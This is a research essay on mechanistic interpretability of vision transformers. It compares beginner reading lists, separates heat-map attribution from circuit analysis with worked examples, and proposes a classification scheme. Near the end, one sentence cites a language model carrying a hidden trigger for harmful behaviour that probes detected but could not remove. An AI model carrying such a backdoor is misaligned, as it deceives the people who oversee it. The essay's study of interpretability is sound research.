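Joseph and colleagues found 500 or more active features per patch in CLIP, which raises the question of whether image features are sparse enough for sparse autoencoders. They offer several possible explanations for this density. Images may contain more information than text, training methods borrowed from language may suit images badly, or patches may be large units. The CLIP model divides an image into about 50 patches, while GPT-2, a small language model, can take 1,024 tokens. At 500 features each, the patches have about 25,000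 active features in total. This is similar to the total for 1,024 tokens, which have 12 to 74 features each, or between 12,000 and 76,000 altogether. But limiting the autoencoder to 64 or 128 active features per patch still left some features with several unrelated meanings, so settings that work for language can't simply be copied to vision.

The survey by Lin and colleagues concludes that methods from language models work on multimodal models with moderate changes, but the findings can be quite different. Causal tracing, which disturbs a model's internal states to find the ones that matter, showed that MLP blocks in the middle layers are important for recalling facts in language models. In a text-to-image diffusion model, the same approach traced visual attributes to the first self-attention layer of the text encoder, so a researcher who assumed the earlier result applied would have edited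 the wrong part of the model.

Murphy's 2026 study shows how vision research can borrow from language and still need something new. He takes the idea of the residual stream from work on language models, then deals with dense attention by making communication costly during training. Each of the 36 attention heads in a very small ViT has to send its output through a noisy channel, and training minimises

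L = L_cls + β · (information sent by all heads),

where L_cls is the usual classification error and β sets the price of information. A high price leaves only a few heads active, which makes them easier to study one by one. Sending about one nat (roughly 1.4 bits) for every ten patches raised accuracy by one to two percentage points over a model without attention, and about one nat per patch added roughly two more. Without communication, the patches in one image often voted for the equivalent of more than 50 different classes. As the price fell, they moved towards agreement.

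How patches combine their evidence is easier to see in this modified model than in an ordinary ViT. Even with the penalty set to zero, the added channels left accuracy about a point below that of the unmodified model. Someone would still have to check whether the same heads do the same jobs in a normally trained ViT.

Żukowska and colleagues have partly met the sceptics' demand for practical results by suppressing a circuit in CLIP to protect it from pasted-text attacks. Their comparison with random circuits doesn't show whether retraining CLIP on attacked images would have worked just as well. Barez and colleagues likewise ask whether simpler methods could achieve the same result in language models, and they consider the safety benefits largely untested there too.

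## Personal and community reading lists

Besides surveys, beginners in mechanistic interpretability can use reading lists that some researchers publish for them. A list meant to train newcomers doesn't need to be complete, so omitting a paper isn't in itself a fault. But such a list misleads readers who assume it covers the whole field and conclude that nobody works on the topics it omits.

### Nanda's two lists

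The best-known example is Neel Nanda's *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers*, published in late 2022 for people entering the field, especially those interested in large language models. Nanda chose the papers solely by his own opinion, and he warns that other researchers would disagree with some of it. He also tells readers how to read each paper. For *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, for example, he recommends studying the parts on the residual stream and attention heads closely and skipping the part on eigenvalues.

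The list has four levels of priority, the third of which is divided into language models, algorithmic tasks and image circuits. It has 25 entries, counting papers named under another entry as part of that entry. Three entries are not papers: a code library, a collection of neuron visualisations and a podcast interview. The count excludes 15 titles that he meant to add later, none of which is a vision study.

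Eight of the 25 entries concern vision models, and two of them are in the top two levels. One is the 2020 article in which Olah and colleagues introduced circuits. The other covers their work on curve detectors, a family of neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to curved lines. After figuring out how these neurons work, the researchers wrote the weights for artificial replacements by hand, put these into the network and compared the modified network's performance with the original's. Nanda calls this a gold standard for interpretability.

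None of the eight is about a vision transformer. Most concern InceptionV1 or similar networks, and the one study of CLIP used a version with a convolutional image encoder. Nanda values the image work mainly as a way to learn about networks in general. He tells readers of the curve detector articles to consider which techniques would carry over to language models, and says feature visualisation mostly doesn't.

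In 2024 he replaced the list with a second version for people who want to catch up quickly. He says it isn't a comprehensive review and strongly favours recent work. The new headings are mostly concepts and techniques, such as superposition, sparse autoencoders and activation patching, and the heading for images is gone. By the same counting rule, the list has 34 entries. The only vision study is again the CLIP study, now the last entry in a "bonus" section of papers that he doesn't consider essential.

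The vision share falls from 10 of 28 to 1 of 41 if every paper with its own annotated item counts separately.

He also cut vision entries more heavily than the rest. The second version keeps only one of the first version's eight vision entries, compared with nine of the 17 others, counting his post on grokking (a network's sudden shift from memorising to generalising) and the later paper on it as the same work. Age may account for part of this, since most of the vision entries date from 2021 or earlier, but so do several of the language-model entries that he kept. The second version also omits newer vision work that was available, including Gandelsman and colleagues' decomposition of CLIP and an April 2024 post on sparse autoencoders in vision transformers.

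His example of a thoroughly understood component is now an attention head in GPT-2 Small. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, this head finds the earlier occurrence and lowers the word's score. When the researchers removed everything else the head did, about 77% of its effect remained. The example teaches much the same lesson as the curve detectors, that a claim about a component should survive a demanding test. But a newcomer who reads only the second version might not learn that researchers did such work on images first.

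A student of vision transformers can still learn a lot from both versions. Each includes a study of the language model BERT in which researchers looked for the sentences that most strongly activated a particular neuron. The sentences from each dataset had an obvious theme, but the theme differed between datasets. A researcher who names a sparse autoencoder feature "stripes" after looking at its top images from one dataset could be misled in the same way.

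Choosing papers by judgement also favours work that the compiler knows well. Nanda says that the second version of his list recommends much of his own work, and he identifies at least 15 of the 41 papers as by himself, his team or researchers he mentored. Most of those 15 are about language models, so his emphasis on language partly reflects the research around him. An equally careful compiler who supervised vision projects would probably have produced quite a different list.

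About a year and a half after publishing the second version, he wrote that it badly needed an update, though he still thought a year of use justified the five to ten hours he spent writing it. That seems a fair standard for a training list, but it also means a reader in 2026 should look for newer work.

### A survey placed outside the field

The last level of the first list includes *Toward Transparent AI*, Räuker and colleagues' survey of methods for interpreting the inner structures of neural networks. Nanda recommends it as a guide to "the rest of interpretability" and adds that he rarely finds useful insights in most academic work on the subject.

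A reader asked Nanda why he had put the survey there. Its abstract and introduction describe a focus on "inner interpretability", meaning what a network has learned and how it is organised inside, which the reader thought fit mechanistic interpretability quite well. Nanda replied that this was a fair point. He said he had only skimmed the survey, had the impression that much of it wouldn't interest him, and might change his mind after reading it properly.

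Bereska and Gavves treat mechanistic interpretability as one approach within inner interpretability. By their definitions, a survey of inner interpretability includes mechanistic work along with other approaches, so the reader had a good case. The second version of the list omits the survey, which removes one route to research from outside Nanda's community.

Another reader asked why people in AI safety tend to dismiss academic interpretability. Nanda said he was somewhat confused about this too. He suggested that mechanistic work had been hard to publish, which would discourage academics from doing it. But he also said that the academic work might be good and that he might just be prejudiced against it.

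Nanda's frankness helps readers judge how far to rely on the heading. A heading in a published survey may be based on an equally quick look at a paper, but readers would rarely find out. Comments also led to corrections in the second version. After one researcher objected that *A Mathematical Framework* overstates how fully it explains very small transformers, Nanda added a warning to that entry. When another challenged his description of one study as perhaps the only truly rigorous example of its kind, he changed it to "one of the most" rigorous. Such comments can correct mistakes within days, although, unlike in peer review, nobody had to approve the list before it appeared.

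### A list for research on vision transformers

*Papers for Vision Transformers (ViT) and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), by Sonia Joseph, lists papers that helped her prepare for mechanistic research on vision transformers. Joseph, who later led the development of the Prisma toolkit, calls the list incomplete and gives no other rule for selecting papers. The list has 20 entries and no annotations.

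| Heading | Entries | What they study |
|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformers | 7 | ViT design, scaling, robustness and internal representations |
| Feature Visualization and Interpretability | 4 | Two studies of CLIP's internals, two of feature visualisation |
| Mechanistic Interpretability | 6 | Five on language models or toy models, one on self-supervised learning |
| Training Dynamics and Phase Transitions | 3 | Language models and small algorithmic tasks |

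Nine of the 20 entries concern vision transformers (ViTs), but only four mainly study a model's internals: the register paper, Raghu and colleagues' comparison with convolutional networks, Gandelsman and colleagues' decomposition of CLIP, and Chen and colleagues' work on explaining vision models through text. The other five are a paper on the original design, one on scaling it, a general survey, and two studies of how ViTs behave under difficult conditions. Eight entries are about language models or toy models, and the remaining three are about vision or self-supervised learning more generally.

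None of the six papers Joseph lists under "Mechanistic Interpretability" studies a vision transformer. She puts Gandelsman and colleagues' work on attention heads under feature visualisation, although it meets even the causal criterion of Barez and colleagues. A reader who relied on her headings would conclude that no mechanistic work on vision transformers existed in 2023.

The arrangement makes sense as preparation for research, because someone starting such a project needs to know the architecture and the methods, and most of the methods had come from language models. But the list lacks the original papers on CLIP, DINO and masked autoencoders, so a student would have to learn elsewhere how much the pretraining objective matters. Joseph has since archived the site, with a notice that most of it was out of date by 2024.

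### A community list that aims at completeness

Programmers often share collections of links on GitHub, a site for publishing code, under names that begin with "awesome". One person usually maintains the list, and others can suggest additions. A typical example, *Awesome Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2024), survives as a copy on Ecosyste.ms, a service that indexes such lists. The maintainer started the list in June 2024, and the copy includes changes up to 19 September.

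The maintainer wants to collect "all relevant resources" to help beginners start and keep researchers up to date. Readers can report gaps by opening a GitHub issue. The maintainer doesn't define "relevant", describe a search or name any rejected papers. The maintainer's aim is much more ambitious than Nanda's or Joseph's, so it is fair to count the list's omissions as flaws.

The copy has about 190 paper entries in eight categories. At least four papers appear twice, usually once as a preprint and once as a workshop paper. Reviewers who follow PRISMA would have removed and counted these duplicates. Two-thirds of the entries are in one category, "Interpretable Analysis of LLMs", so the headings give readers little help in finding papers on a specific topic such as circuits.

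"Interpretability in Vision LLMs" has 11 entries. The name suggests language models that can also process images, but only two of the papers clearly study systems of that kind. One provides a causal tracing tool for BLIP, a model that connects images with text, and the other tests image-text models by altering their inputs. Most of the rest are about models that take only images. They include a study applying sparse autoencoders to InceptionV1 and three papers with "vision transformers" or "ViTs" in their titles:

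- *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*
- *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*
- *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*

Because its heading is loose, the list includes studies of image-only ViTs, which the surveys by Lin and colleagues and by Rai and colleagues leave out. But a student of vision transformers has no reason to look for these studies in a list about large language models.

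Other vision work is scattered through the list. The 2024 post on sparse autoencoders in vision transformers and Olah and colleagues' introduction to circuits in image models are both under sparse autoencoders. A software library that extends layer-wise relevance propagation to vision transformers is listed with the other libraries. This brings the vision papers and posts to at least 13, or about 7% of the entries.

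Ecosyste.ms' copy also shows how lists reinforce one another. It links to both versions of Nanda's list and to five other collections, all of them about language models. These lists aren't independent samples, since their compilers read and link to one another. A newcomer who followed every link would find hundreds of papers and could reasonably mistake the lists' agreement for independent evidence that the field is almost entirely about language.

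### The lists compared

| List | Selection rule | Entries | Vision | ViTs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda, first version | Personal opinion | 25 | 8 | 0 |
| Nanda, second version | Personal opinion, favouring recent work | 34 | 1 | 0 |
| Joseph | Papers she found helpful | 20 | 12 | 9 |
| Ecosyste.ms' copy of the GitHub list | "Relevant"; readers can report gaps | About 190 | At least 13 | At least 4 |

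The count of vision transformer papers in the GitHub list is a minimum because it is based on titles alone, and some of the list's other vision papers also test ViTs.

Fantozzi and Naldi's query found two of the eight studies used earlier to test their search. Joseph lists neither of those two, but she lists three of the six that the query missed: those by Raghu and colleagues, Gandelsman and colleagues, and Darcet and colleagues. The GitHub list has none of the eight, though it includes the paper that extends Gandelsman and colleagues' method beyond CLIP.

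The sample is small, and three of the eight papers are mainly about heat maps, which Joseph wasn't looking for. But the result shows why a personal list is a useful supplement to a database search, because her choices didn't depend on the wording of a paper's abstract.

### Newer lists and workshop proceedings

The GitHub list's introduction calls it an "active repository", but in November 2025 Ecosyste.ms' *mechanistic interpretability* page showed that the list had last been updated about a year earlier. The maintainer added at least one survey after September 2024, since it appears in a later copy of the list but not in the earlier one. The later copy, on Context Awesome's *awesome-interpretability-in-large-language-models* page, still had the vision category in June 2026 and gave a total of 239 resources, including tools and blog posts.

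The same page showed the list as "last refreshed" five hours earlier. This most likely refers to Context Awesome's own copy, so it could mislead readers about whether anyone still maintained the list. GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like or want to find again, are also a poor guide to maintenance. The list's stars rose from 267 in October 2024 to 401 in June 2026, although the list barely changed in at least the first year of that period.

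Most of the alternatives are also limited in scope. Rai and colleagues maintain a paper collection with their survey, but judging by its name, it covers only language models. Another community list, on Context Awesome's *awesome llm interpretability* page, has headings such as "LLM Interpretability Tools". It covers a broader range of work on language models, including a general survey of them and a method for detecting their false statements.

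Lists on multimodal models are more relevant to vision. Ecosyste.ms describes one, Awesome-LMMs-Mechanistic-Interpretability, as a collection of surveys, blog posts and papers on how large multimodal models represent and combine information. Image-only encoders such as DINO would again be out of scope.

siriuslala's personal list, *Interpretability (& other areas) for Multimodal Models*, was online in March 2026 and is more useful for CLIP. It includes Gandelsman and colleagues' paper, a later study of how neurons in CLIP affect the output indirectly through other components, and a heading for work on CLIP's different layers. The compiler says they started with interpretability and later added papers from other fields for convenience. That is reasonable for personal notes, but it makes the number of papers under any heading almost meaningless as evidence of research activity.

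Workshop proceedings are a better source of recent work specifically on vision. CVF's *Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision* (2025) collects papers from a workshop at CVPR, a major computer vision conference. One paper studies how vision transformers work by removing information at particular frequencies, and another uses sparse autoencoders to investigate why different branches of InceptionV1 specialise. Both appeared after the second version of Nanda's list and the last known update of the GitHub list.

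CVF's *How Do Vision Models Work?* (2026) followed a year later, from another CVPR workshop. Its papers include a study by Tartaglini and Lepori of whether vision transformers use the continuity of lines to decide which parts of an image belong to the same object. Proceedings like these give vision students papers too recent for the older lists, but they don't replace a reading list for beginners, because they have no annotations and contain only what researchers submitted and the organisers accepted.

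## Separating input attribution from mechanism

Surveys and reading lists use "interpretability" for heat maps, probes and circuits alike, so newcomers have to work out for themselves what kind of claim each method supports. It helps to ask whether the method examines the model's internal parts and whether it intervenes on them. These questions follow the criteria that Barez and colleagues set for mechanistic work.

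The table applies the questions to eight cases. In it, "Beyond Attention" refers to the relevance method of Chefer, Gur and Wolf, and "steering" means strengthening or weakening a feature while the model runs.

| Method | Examines internal parts? | Intervenes on them? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | Yes, attention weights | No | A score for each patch |
| Beyond Attention | Yes, attention, relevance and gradients | No | A score for each patch, for one class |
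| ViT-CX | Yes, late patch vectors | No, it masks the image | A score for each patch, for one class |
| AtMan | Yes, attention scores | Yes | A score for each patch or word, for one output |
| Linear probe | Yes, activations | No | Whether a layer carries certain information |
| SAE features without steering | Yes, activations | No | Which features are active |
| SAE features with steering | Yes, activations | Yes | What changes when a feature is stronger or weaker |
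| ViT circuit | Yes, heads, MLP blocks and their connections | Yes | Connections that can produce a behaviour |

All eight examine internal parts, so asking whether a method does this only separates them from methods such as RISE, which masks the image at random and records the output. Asking whether a method intervenes divides the eight further, but it groups AtMan, which produces heat maps, with work on circuits.

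### Attention rollout with two tokens and two layers

*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) introduced attention rollout, which was designed for text models. After a few layers, each token's vector contains information from many other tokens. If a vision transformer's class token attends to a patch in the last layer, it therefore also takes in information from other tokens. Rollout is meant to trace the attention back to the input.

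It relies on a simplified picture of a layer. If V holds the token vectors and W the attention weights averaged over heads, the next layer's vectors are

V + WV = (W + I)V

where the identity matrix I represents the residual stream. Abnar and Zuidema halve the sum so that each row still adds up to one, which gives A = 0.5W + 0.5I for each layer. They then multiply these matrices, with later layers on the left.

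This example uses a model with a class token, one patch and two layers. Each pair of numbers below gives the weight on the class token, then the weight on the patch.

| Receiving token | Layer 1, W | Layer 1, A | Layer 2, W | Layer 2, A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class token | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.7, 0.3 |
| Patch | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.1, 0.9 |

Information from the patch can move to the class token in layer 1 and stay there through layer 2, which contributes 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, or it can stay in the patch through layer 1 and move in layer 2, which contributes 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Rollout adds these to give the patch a score of 0.28, and assigns the remaining 0.72 to the class token's own starting vector. In ViT-B/16, the class token's row of the final matrix has 196 patch scores, which make up the heat map.

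Now suppose the patch's value vector is zero in both layers. The class token still gives the patch weights of 0.2 and 0.6, but these weights multiply a zero vector, so the patch adds nothing to the class token. Rollout still gives 0.28 because its formula adds whole token vectors where an attention head would add value vectors. The formula also leaves out the MLP blocks.

The calculation doesn't use the classification head either, which is why the map is the same for every class. It also doesn't involve altering the model to test whether the patch matters, so the 0.28 summarizes attention weights and doesn't measure the patch's effect.

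The order of multiplication is easy to get wrong. With layer 1 on the left, the patch's score would be 0.36. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, write rollout with layer 1 on the left, which is correct because they number their layers backwards from the output. Kashefi and colleagues reprint the formula without saying which end they count from. Both versions also omit the halving, which is harmless because it only doubles every score once per layer.

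Abnar and Zuidema tested their method, rollout, on a six-layer model that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural. They replaced words one at a time with an "unknown" token and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. In the last layer, the rank correlation with these changes was 0.71 for rollout and 0.29 for raw attention, which is decent evidence that rollout improves on raw attention in that model. On a larger model trained to judge sentiment, they compared rollout with input gradients instead, and the correlation was only 0.13. They warn that the method makes "many simplifying assumptions".

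Later papers differ in how much they claim for attention rollout. *GMAR* (2025), which proposes a version that weights the heads by gradients, describes the original method as a technique for interpreting the "internal mechanisms of ViTs".

 

*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) argues that rollout is closer to the forward pass than gradient methods are, because attention matrices control what reaches the class token. This is a reasonable argument that rollout examines internal parts of the model. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) is more careful about what this implies, using words such as "influence" only for what rollout calculates, not for how the model's hidden states change.

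### Relevance, gradients and the word "causal"

Beyond Attention fills some of these gaps. Chefer and colleagues start with a relevance of 1 for the chosen class and 0 for every other class, and pass it back through all the layers. The total should stay the same at each step. But where the residual stream adds two vectors, their relevance scores could be 1,000 and −999, which add up to 1 but are useless. The method rescales them to prevent this. The resulting map depends on the class and on computations that rollout leaves out, including the value vectors.

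Chefer and colleagues call their approach "a mechanistic one". They seem to mean a practical procedure, because they then say they want to avoid controversies about what counts as an explanation and do well on accepted benchmarks. A reader who knows the current meaning of "mechanistic" could easily misunderstand them.

The method uses gradients instead of intervening on the model. Gradients predict the effect of a very small change, and that prediction can be badly wrong for a large change. Suppose the "zebra" score rises by 4 as a head's output goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat as the output increases further. If the output is 2, the gradient is zero and the head looks unimportant, but setting the output to 0 would lower the score by 4.

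In *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers*, Buratti, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) say that their head weights capture each head's "causal influence". They calculate the weights from attention, gradients and how concentrated the attention is, without changing any head. They test the finished maps by inserting and deleting parts of the image, which tests claims about pixels rather than heads.

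The same paper describes perturbation methods, including ViT-CX, as treating the network as a black box. ViT-CX does so when it tests the image, but it makes its masks from the model's own patch vectors.

### AtMan, an intervention that explains the input

AtMan is harder to place. Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *AtMan*, explain an output by turning down the attention to one token at a time. Before each head converts its query-key scores into weights, they multiply the scores for that token by 0.1. They do this in every layer and head, leave the value vectors alone, and run the model again. The token's score is the resulting increase in the model's loss on the target output:

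score(i) = loss with token i suppressed − original loss

In one example, the text is "Ben likes to eat burgers and" and the target is "fries". The original loss is 1.72, and "burgers" gets the highest score, 14.2.

AtMan's suppression doesn't always reduce attention to a token. Multiplying a query-key score of 3 by 0.1 lowers the token's attention weight, but multiplying a score of −3 by 0.1 gives −0.3, which raises the weight. AtMan's attribution scores may therefore mix the effects of reducing and increasing attention.

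An object in an image usually covers several patches, so suppressing one of them may change little. For images, AtMan therefore also suppresses patches whose starting vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the chosen patch's vector. A patch's score is then the effect of suppressing the whole group.

AtMan uses causal evidence to reach a conclusion about the input, and Deiseroth and colleagues reasonably call it a perturbation method. By the two questions, it looks as mechanistic as a circuit, because it changes attention inside the model and they use the same change to steer a language model's text towards or away from a word in the prompt. But a high score shows only that attention to a token matters somewhere in the model. It can't show where, because AtMan changes every layer and head at once.

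If AtMan suppressed a token in one head at a time, it would produce scores for heads and be a tool for studying mechanism. Deiseroth and colleagues briefly tried applying the suppression unevenly and found that it performed worse. But they were judging the quality of input maps, so their result provides little evidence about how well head-by-head suppression would locate important heads.

Most of the image experiments in AtMan manipulate a language model rather than a ViT. In MAGMA, the main model tested, a CLIP encoder turns the image into tokens, and AtMan changes how the language model attends to them. The exception is an experiment on the image encoder of BLIP, another image-text model.

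The AtMan paper compares attribution maps with hand-drawn outlines of objects. On MAGMA, AtMan's mean average precision was 65.5%, against 60.5% for Integrated Gradients and 58.3% for Beyond Attention. The objects covered 56% of the image on average, so random scores should reach a precision of about 56%. Agreement with an outline also doesn't show that the model relied on the object.

### A circuit in a vision transformer

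Żukowska and colleagues provide the clearest mechanistic case because they identify the connections that carry out a task, here recognising a class such as "zebra". They studied OpenCLIP ViT-B/32, an open version of CLIP, and a ViT-B trained on ImageNet labels.

Vi-CD tests connections by activation patching with photographs from which software has removed the object. A model with L layers and H heads per layer has on the order of L²H² connections, too many to test individually. Vi-CD therefore merges the inputs of all the heads in an attention block into one node, which cuts the number of connections by a factor of about H. The resulting circuit can show which head sent a signal, but not which head in a later block used it.

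For each class, the researchers set the threshold for dropping a connection so that the circuit kept more than 80% of the model's performance. To test faithfulness, they then used activations from the original photograph for the circuit's connections and activations from the edited one for all the others. They measured classification accuracy rather than the quantity that had guided the search. By this measure, fewer than 10% of ViT-B's connections were enough.

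Related classes had similar circuits in OpenCLIP. The circuits for two breeds of corgi overlapped more with each other than with the circuit for "revolver", which was closest to the circuits for other guns.

High accuracy on zebra photographs doesn't show that the circuit would reject a horse. The researchers partly address this by reporting that combined circuits for two classes can tell those classes apart. How many classes they tested is not clear. The main text mentions every ImageNet class, but the appendix refers to the ten classes of the smaller Imagenette dataset and lists thresholds for 20 classes.

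The edited photographs keep the original background, so a connection that carries only background information looks the same in both versions, and Vi-CD removes it from the circuit. If the model partly recognises zebras by the grass around them, the circuit won't show this, although a heat map might.

The steering results are stronger evidence of cause, but the researchers reported each one at the steering strength that cut the success of pasted-text attacks by 90%, so the size of that cut was largely fixed in advance. The loss of accuracy on clean images is more informative. It was about one percentage point for large text but seven for text around the edge of the picture. For large text, steering also raised accuracy on attacked images from 34.7% to 50.0%, compared with 57.0% for the unsteered model on clean images.

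### Reasons to keep them together

Attribution can speed up the search for circuits. Vi-CD has to patch every connection at least once, which is slow for large models. Edge attribution patching (EAP) instead uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching, applying a form of input attribution's mathematics to internal connections. A variant, EAP-IG, uses Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients. In the earlier example, the average gradient between outputs of 2 and 0 is 2, and multiplying it by the change of 2 gives the correct effect, 4.

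Żukowska and colleagues compared EAP and EAP-IG with Vi-CD. On ViT-B, EAP did little better than removing connections at random. EAP-IG did clearly better than EAP but still needed about ten times as many connections as Vi-CD for comparable accuracy. Researchers working on language models have also used layer-wise relevance propagation for this purpose. Shortlisting connections by attribution and then confirming them by patching could plausibly help with ViTs, but the comparison didn't test that combination.

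Heat maps can also help people name internal features. Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, note that attention mixes information from distant patches. An SAE feature may be active at a patch of sky because of a zebra elsewhere in the image, and a researcher who looks only at the active patch might name the feature "sky". Their framework pairs each token vector with a map of the input regions that contributed to it, and uses the maps to label features.

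The framework then builds a graph that connects features across layers. Each connection's strength is an attribution score for how much an earlier feature contributed to a later one. Kim and colleagues chose Integrated Gradients to compute these scores because it did best in a test that inserts and deletes features between layers. The test supports the choice of scoring method, but each connection is still an estimate until someone intervenes on it.

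They describe the sequence from input regions to features to connections as "a continuum of explanation". This is a sensible way to investigate one wrong prediction, because a researcher can use the map to choose which features to examine and the graph to choose which connections to test.

### Reasons to separate them

A survey that puts all these methods under one heading makes it easy to mistake a heat map for an account of how the model computed its answer. Kashefi and colleagues, for example, place rollout, Beyond Attention, ViT-CX and AtMan in one taxonomy that doesn't record whether a method intervenes on anything. They list rollout's limitations, including that its map doesn't depend on the predicted class. Fixing those limitations would give a better heat map, but even a perfect one wouldn't show which heads recognised a feature such as stripes.

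If a model mistakes a zebra for a horse, a good attribution map might show that it relied on the animal's outline, but someone who wants to correct the error inside the model still needs to know which parts to change. Barez and colleagues also note that attribution methods can disagree about the same prediction. They add that some methods give much the same explanation whatever the model's parameters, and such explanations can't describe what the model learned.

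Separate headings also have drawbacks. A reader interested in circuits might miss EAP-IG's origins in attribution, and the framework of Kim and colleagues would belong under both. Cross-references would solve these problems without suggesting that the methods support the same claims.

### What the two questions leave open

The questions reliably identify methods that only describe a model. A probe, for example, may detect information that the model never uses. Barez and colleagues cite a language model with a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour. Probes could detect almost perfectly whether the trigger was active, but detecting it didn't remove the behaviour. They also warn that many SAE features may play no causal role, so the table lists features with and without steering separately.

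But the answer to both questions can be yes for a study that doesn't fully explain a mechanism, such as AtMan. Classifying a study also requires asking whether its conclusion is about the input or the model's parts. On that basis, AtMan belongs under input attribution and the ViT circuit under mechanism, even though both rely on internal interventions.

The remaining differences are matters of degree. Steering a feature called "stripes" might make a model more likely to answer "zebra". This would show that the feature can affect the answer, but not that the model normally uses it to recognise zebras. Barez and colleagues likewise say that showing an intervention works is a much weaker claim than identifying a mechanism. A faithful circuit goes further because it shows that a small set of connections is enough for the task. However, circuits for the same class only partly overlap, which suggests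 that other sets would also be enough.

Barez and colleagues use two criteria to define mechanistic analysis, but elsewhere they describe interpretability methods as a spectrum from correlation to cause. The definition and the spectrum are compatible because researchers either intervened or did not, and the strength of the evidence from an intervention depends on the controls and on how precisely it isolates a part. A survey could record both the intervention and the strength of its evidence by stating, for each paper, what the researchers changed, what they measured and whether their conclusion is about the image or the model.

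## Classifying studies by component, model family and pretraining objective

Classifying studies by the component they examine, the model's family and its pretraining objective could help a newcomer find out what attention heads do in DINO, or whether anyone has looked inside a masked autoencoder. Headings such as "attention-based" or "mechanistic" don't help with either question. A reader who knows only that a study intervenes on a model's internal parts still doesn't know which parts, or which model.

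### What makes a taxonomy usable

*A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* (Speith, 2022) compares eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 that present or discuss taxonomies of explanation methods. Many of them treat categories as mutually exclusive, although one method can often belong to several. They also classify some methods differently. Integrated Gradients is gradient-based in one taxonomy and perturbation-based in another, and these labels are reversed for DeepLIFT, a related method. Fantozzi and Naldi avoid this choice by labelling Integrated Gradients as both.

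Speith proposes separate dimensions, such as how a method works and what it produces, and allows several values in many of them. But the number of dimensions has to stay small. Speith objects that one earlier paper's list of more than 30 properties of explanation methods is too long to give an overview.

Schwalbe and Finzel (2023) reviewed over 70 surveys for *A comprehensive taxonomy for explainable artificial intelligence*. They list their main search phrases. For each search, they scanned the titles of the first 300 Google Scholar results, then read the abstracts that looked promising. They complain that many taxonomies serve only as a chapter structure. They intended their own partly to help researchers find combinations of properties that few or no methods have. Chapters make this hard because each paper usually appears in only one, whereas a table with a column for each property lets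 a reader count how many methods have each combination.

### Rules for the three axes

| Axis | Values |
|---|---|
| Component | Patch embedding, attention head, MLP block, residual stream, class token, register token |
| Model family | Image-only encoder, image-text encoder used alone, encoder with a language model |
| Pretraining objective | Labels, image-text contrast, image-image contrast, self-distillation, masking |

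A study counts as examining a component if it reports a finding about what information that component carries or what it does, but not if it only uses the component to calculate something else. Attention rollout uses every attention matrix in the model, but its result is a score for each patch, so its component is listed as "none".

Fantozzi and Naldi classify methods by the signal they use (activation, attention, gradient or perturbation), which is a different property from the component studied. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) uses gradients to estimate which features matter, but its findings concern the residual stream. Readers looking for either gradient methods or work on the residual stream should be able to find it.

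The family code depends on the model whose activations the study records or changes. CLIP's image encoder counts as an image-text encoder even if the study uses no captions, because it was trained on them. A study gets the third value if the encoder passes its output to a language model and the study examines the encoder too. AtMan's experiments on MAGMA change only the language model's attention, so they fall outside the scheme. Lin and colleagues' three families all involve text, so this list needs a value for image-only encoders such as DINO.

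The scheme also excludes studies of convolutional networks, even when their methods could be useful for ViTs. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an SAE on ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network that had learned to recognise aircraft. Some of the features responded to landing gear, cockpits or fuselage windows. Sharma suppressed eight features and compared the effect with that of suppressing random features and that of passing the activations through the SAE without suppressing any. An SAE study of a ViT could use the same controls. But the 49 "patch-level" vectors in Sharma's study correspond to positions in a 7 by 7 convolutional feature map, and the network has no attention heads or class token.

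In the objective entry, a plus sign joins objectives used to train one model, while a comma separates the objectives of different models. DINOv2, for example, is "self-distillation + masking", while DINO is "self-distillation" alone. *Analyzing Local Representations of Self-supervised Vision Transformers* (2024) describes DINOv2 as an extension of iBOT, a method that adds a second term to DINO's loss. For that term, the student receives an image with some patches masked and is trained to match the teacher's output for those patches, which the teacher computes from the full image. Later fine-tuning belongs in a note because it can change the model but isn't part of pretraining.

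### A worked example with CLIP's attention heads

Gandelsman and colleagues' decomposition of CLIP shows how one calculation can lead to different codes. In layer l, head h gives token i an attention weight α and multiplies the token's vector z by a learned matrix W. The result goes into the class token's residual stream. At the end, another matrix, P, maps the class token into the space that images share with text. Leaving aside some rescaling, token i therefore contributes

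c(i, l, h) = P · α(i, l, h) · W(l, h) · z(i, l − 1)

to the image vector through that head. A ViT-B/16 has 197 × 12 × 12 = 28,368 such terms. CLIP compares an image with a caption by a dot product, so each term has its own score for the word "zebra", and a researcher can add up the scores in any order. The invented scores below are for two patches and two heads in one layer.

| | Head A | Head B | Patch total |
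|---|---|---|---|
| Flank patch | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Neck patch | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Head total | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The patch totals form a heat map in which the flank is brighter than the neck. In the head totals, head A contributes twice as much as head B, and the 0.60 in the corner is the layer's total. A paper that reported only the patch totals would get no component label and would belong with the attribution methods. Gandelsman and colleagues also named the roles of individual heads and removed some, so their study gets the labels "attention head", "image-text encoder used alone" and "image-text contrast".

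### Thirteen studies from 2025 and 2026

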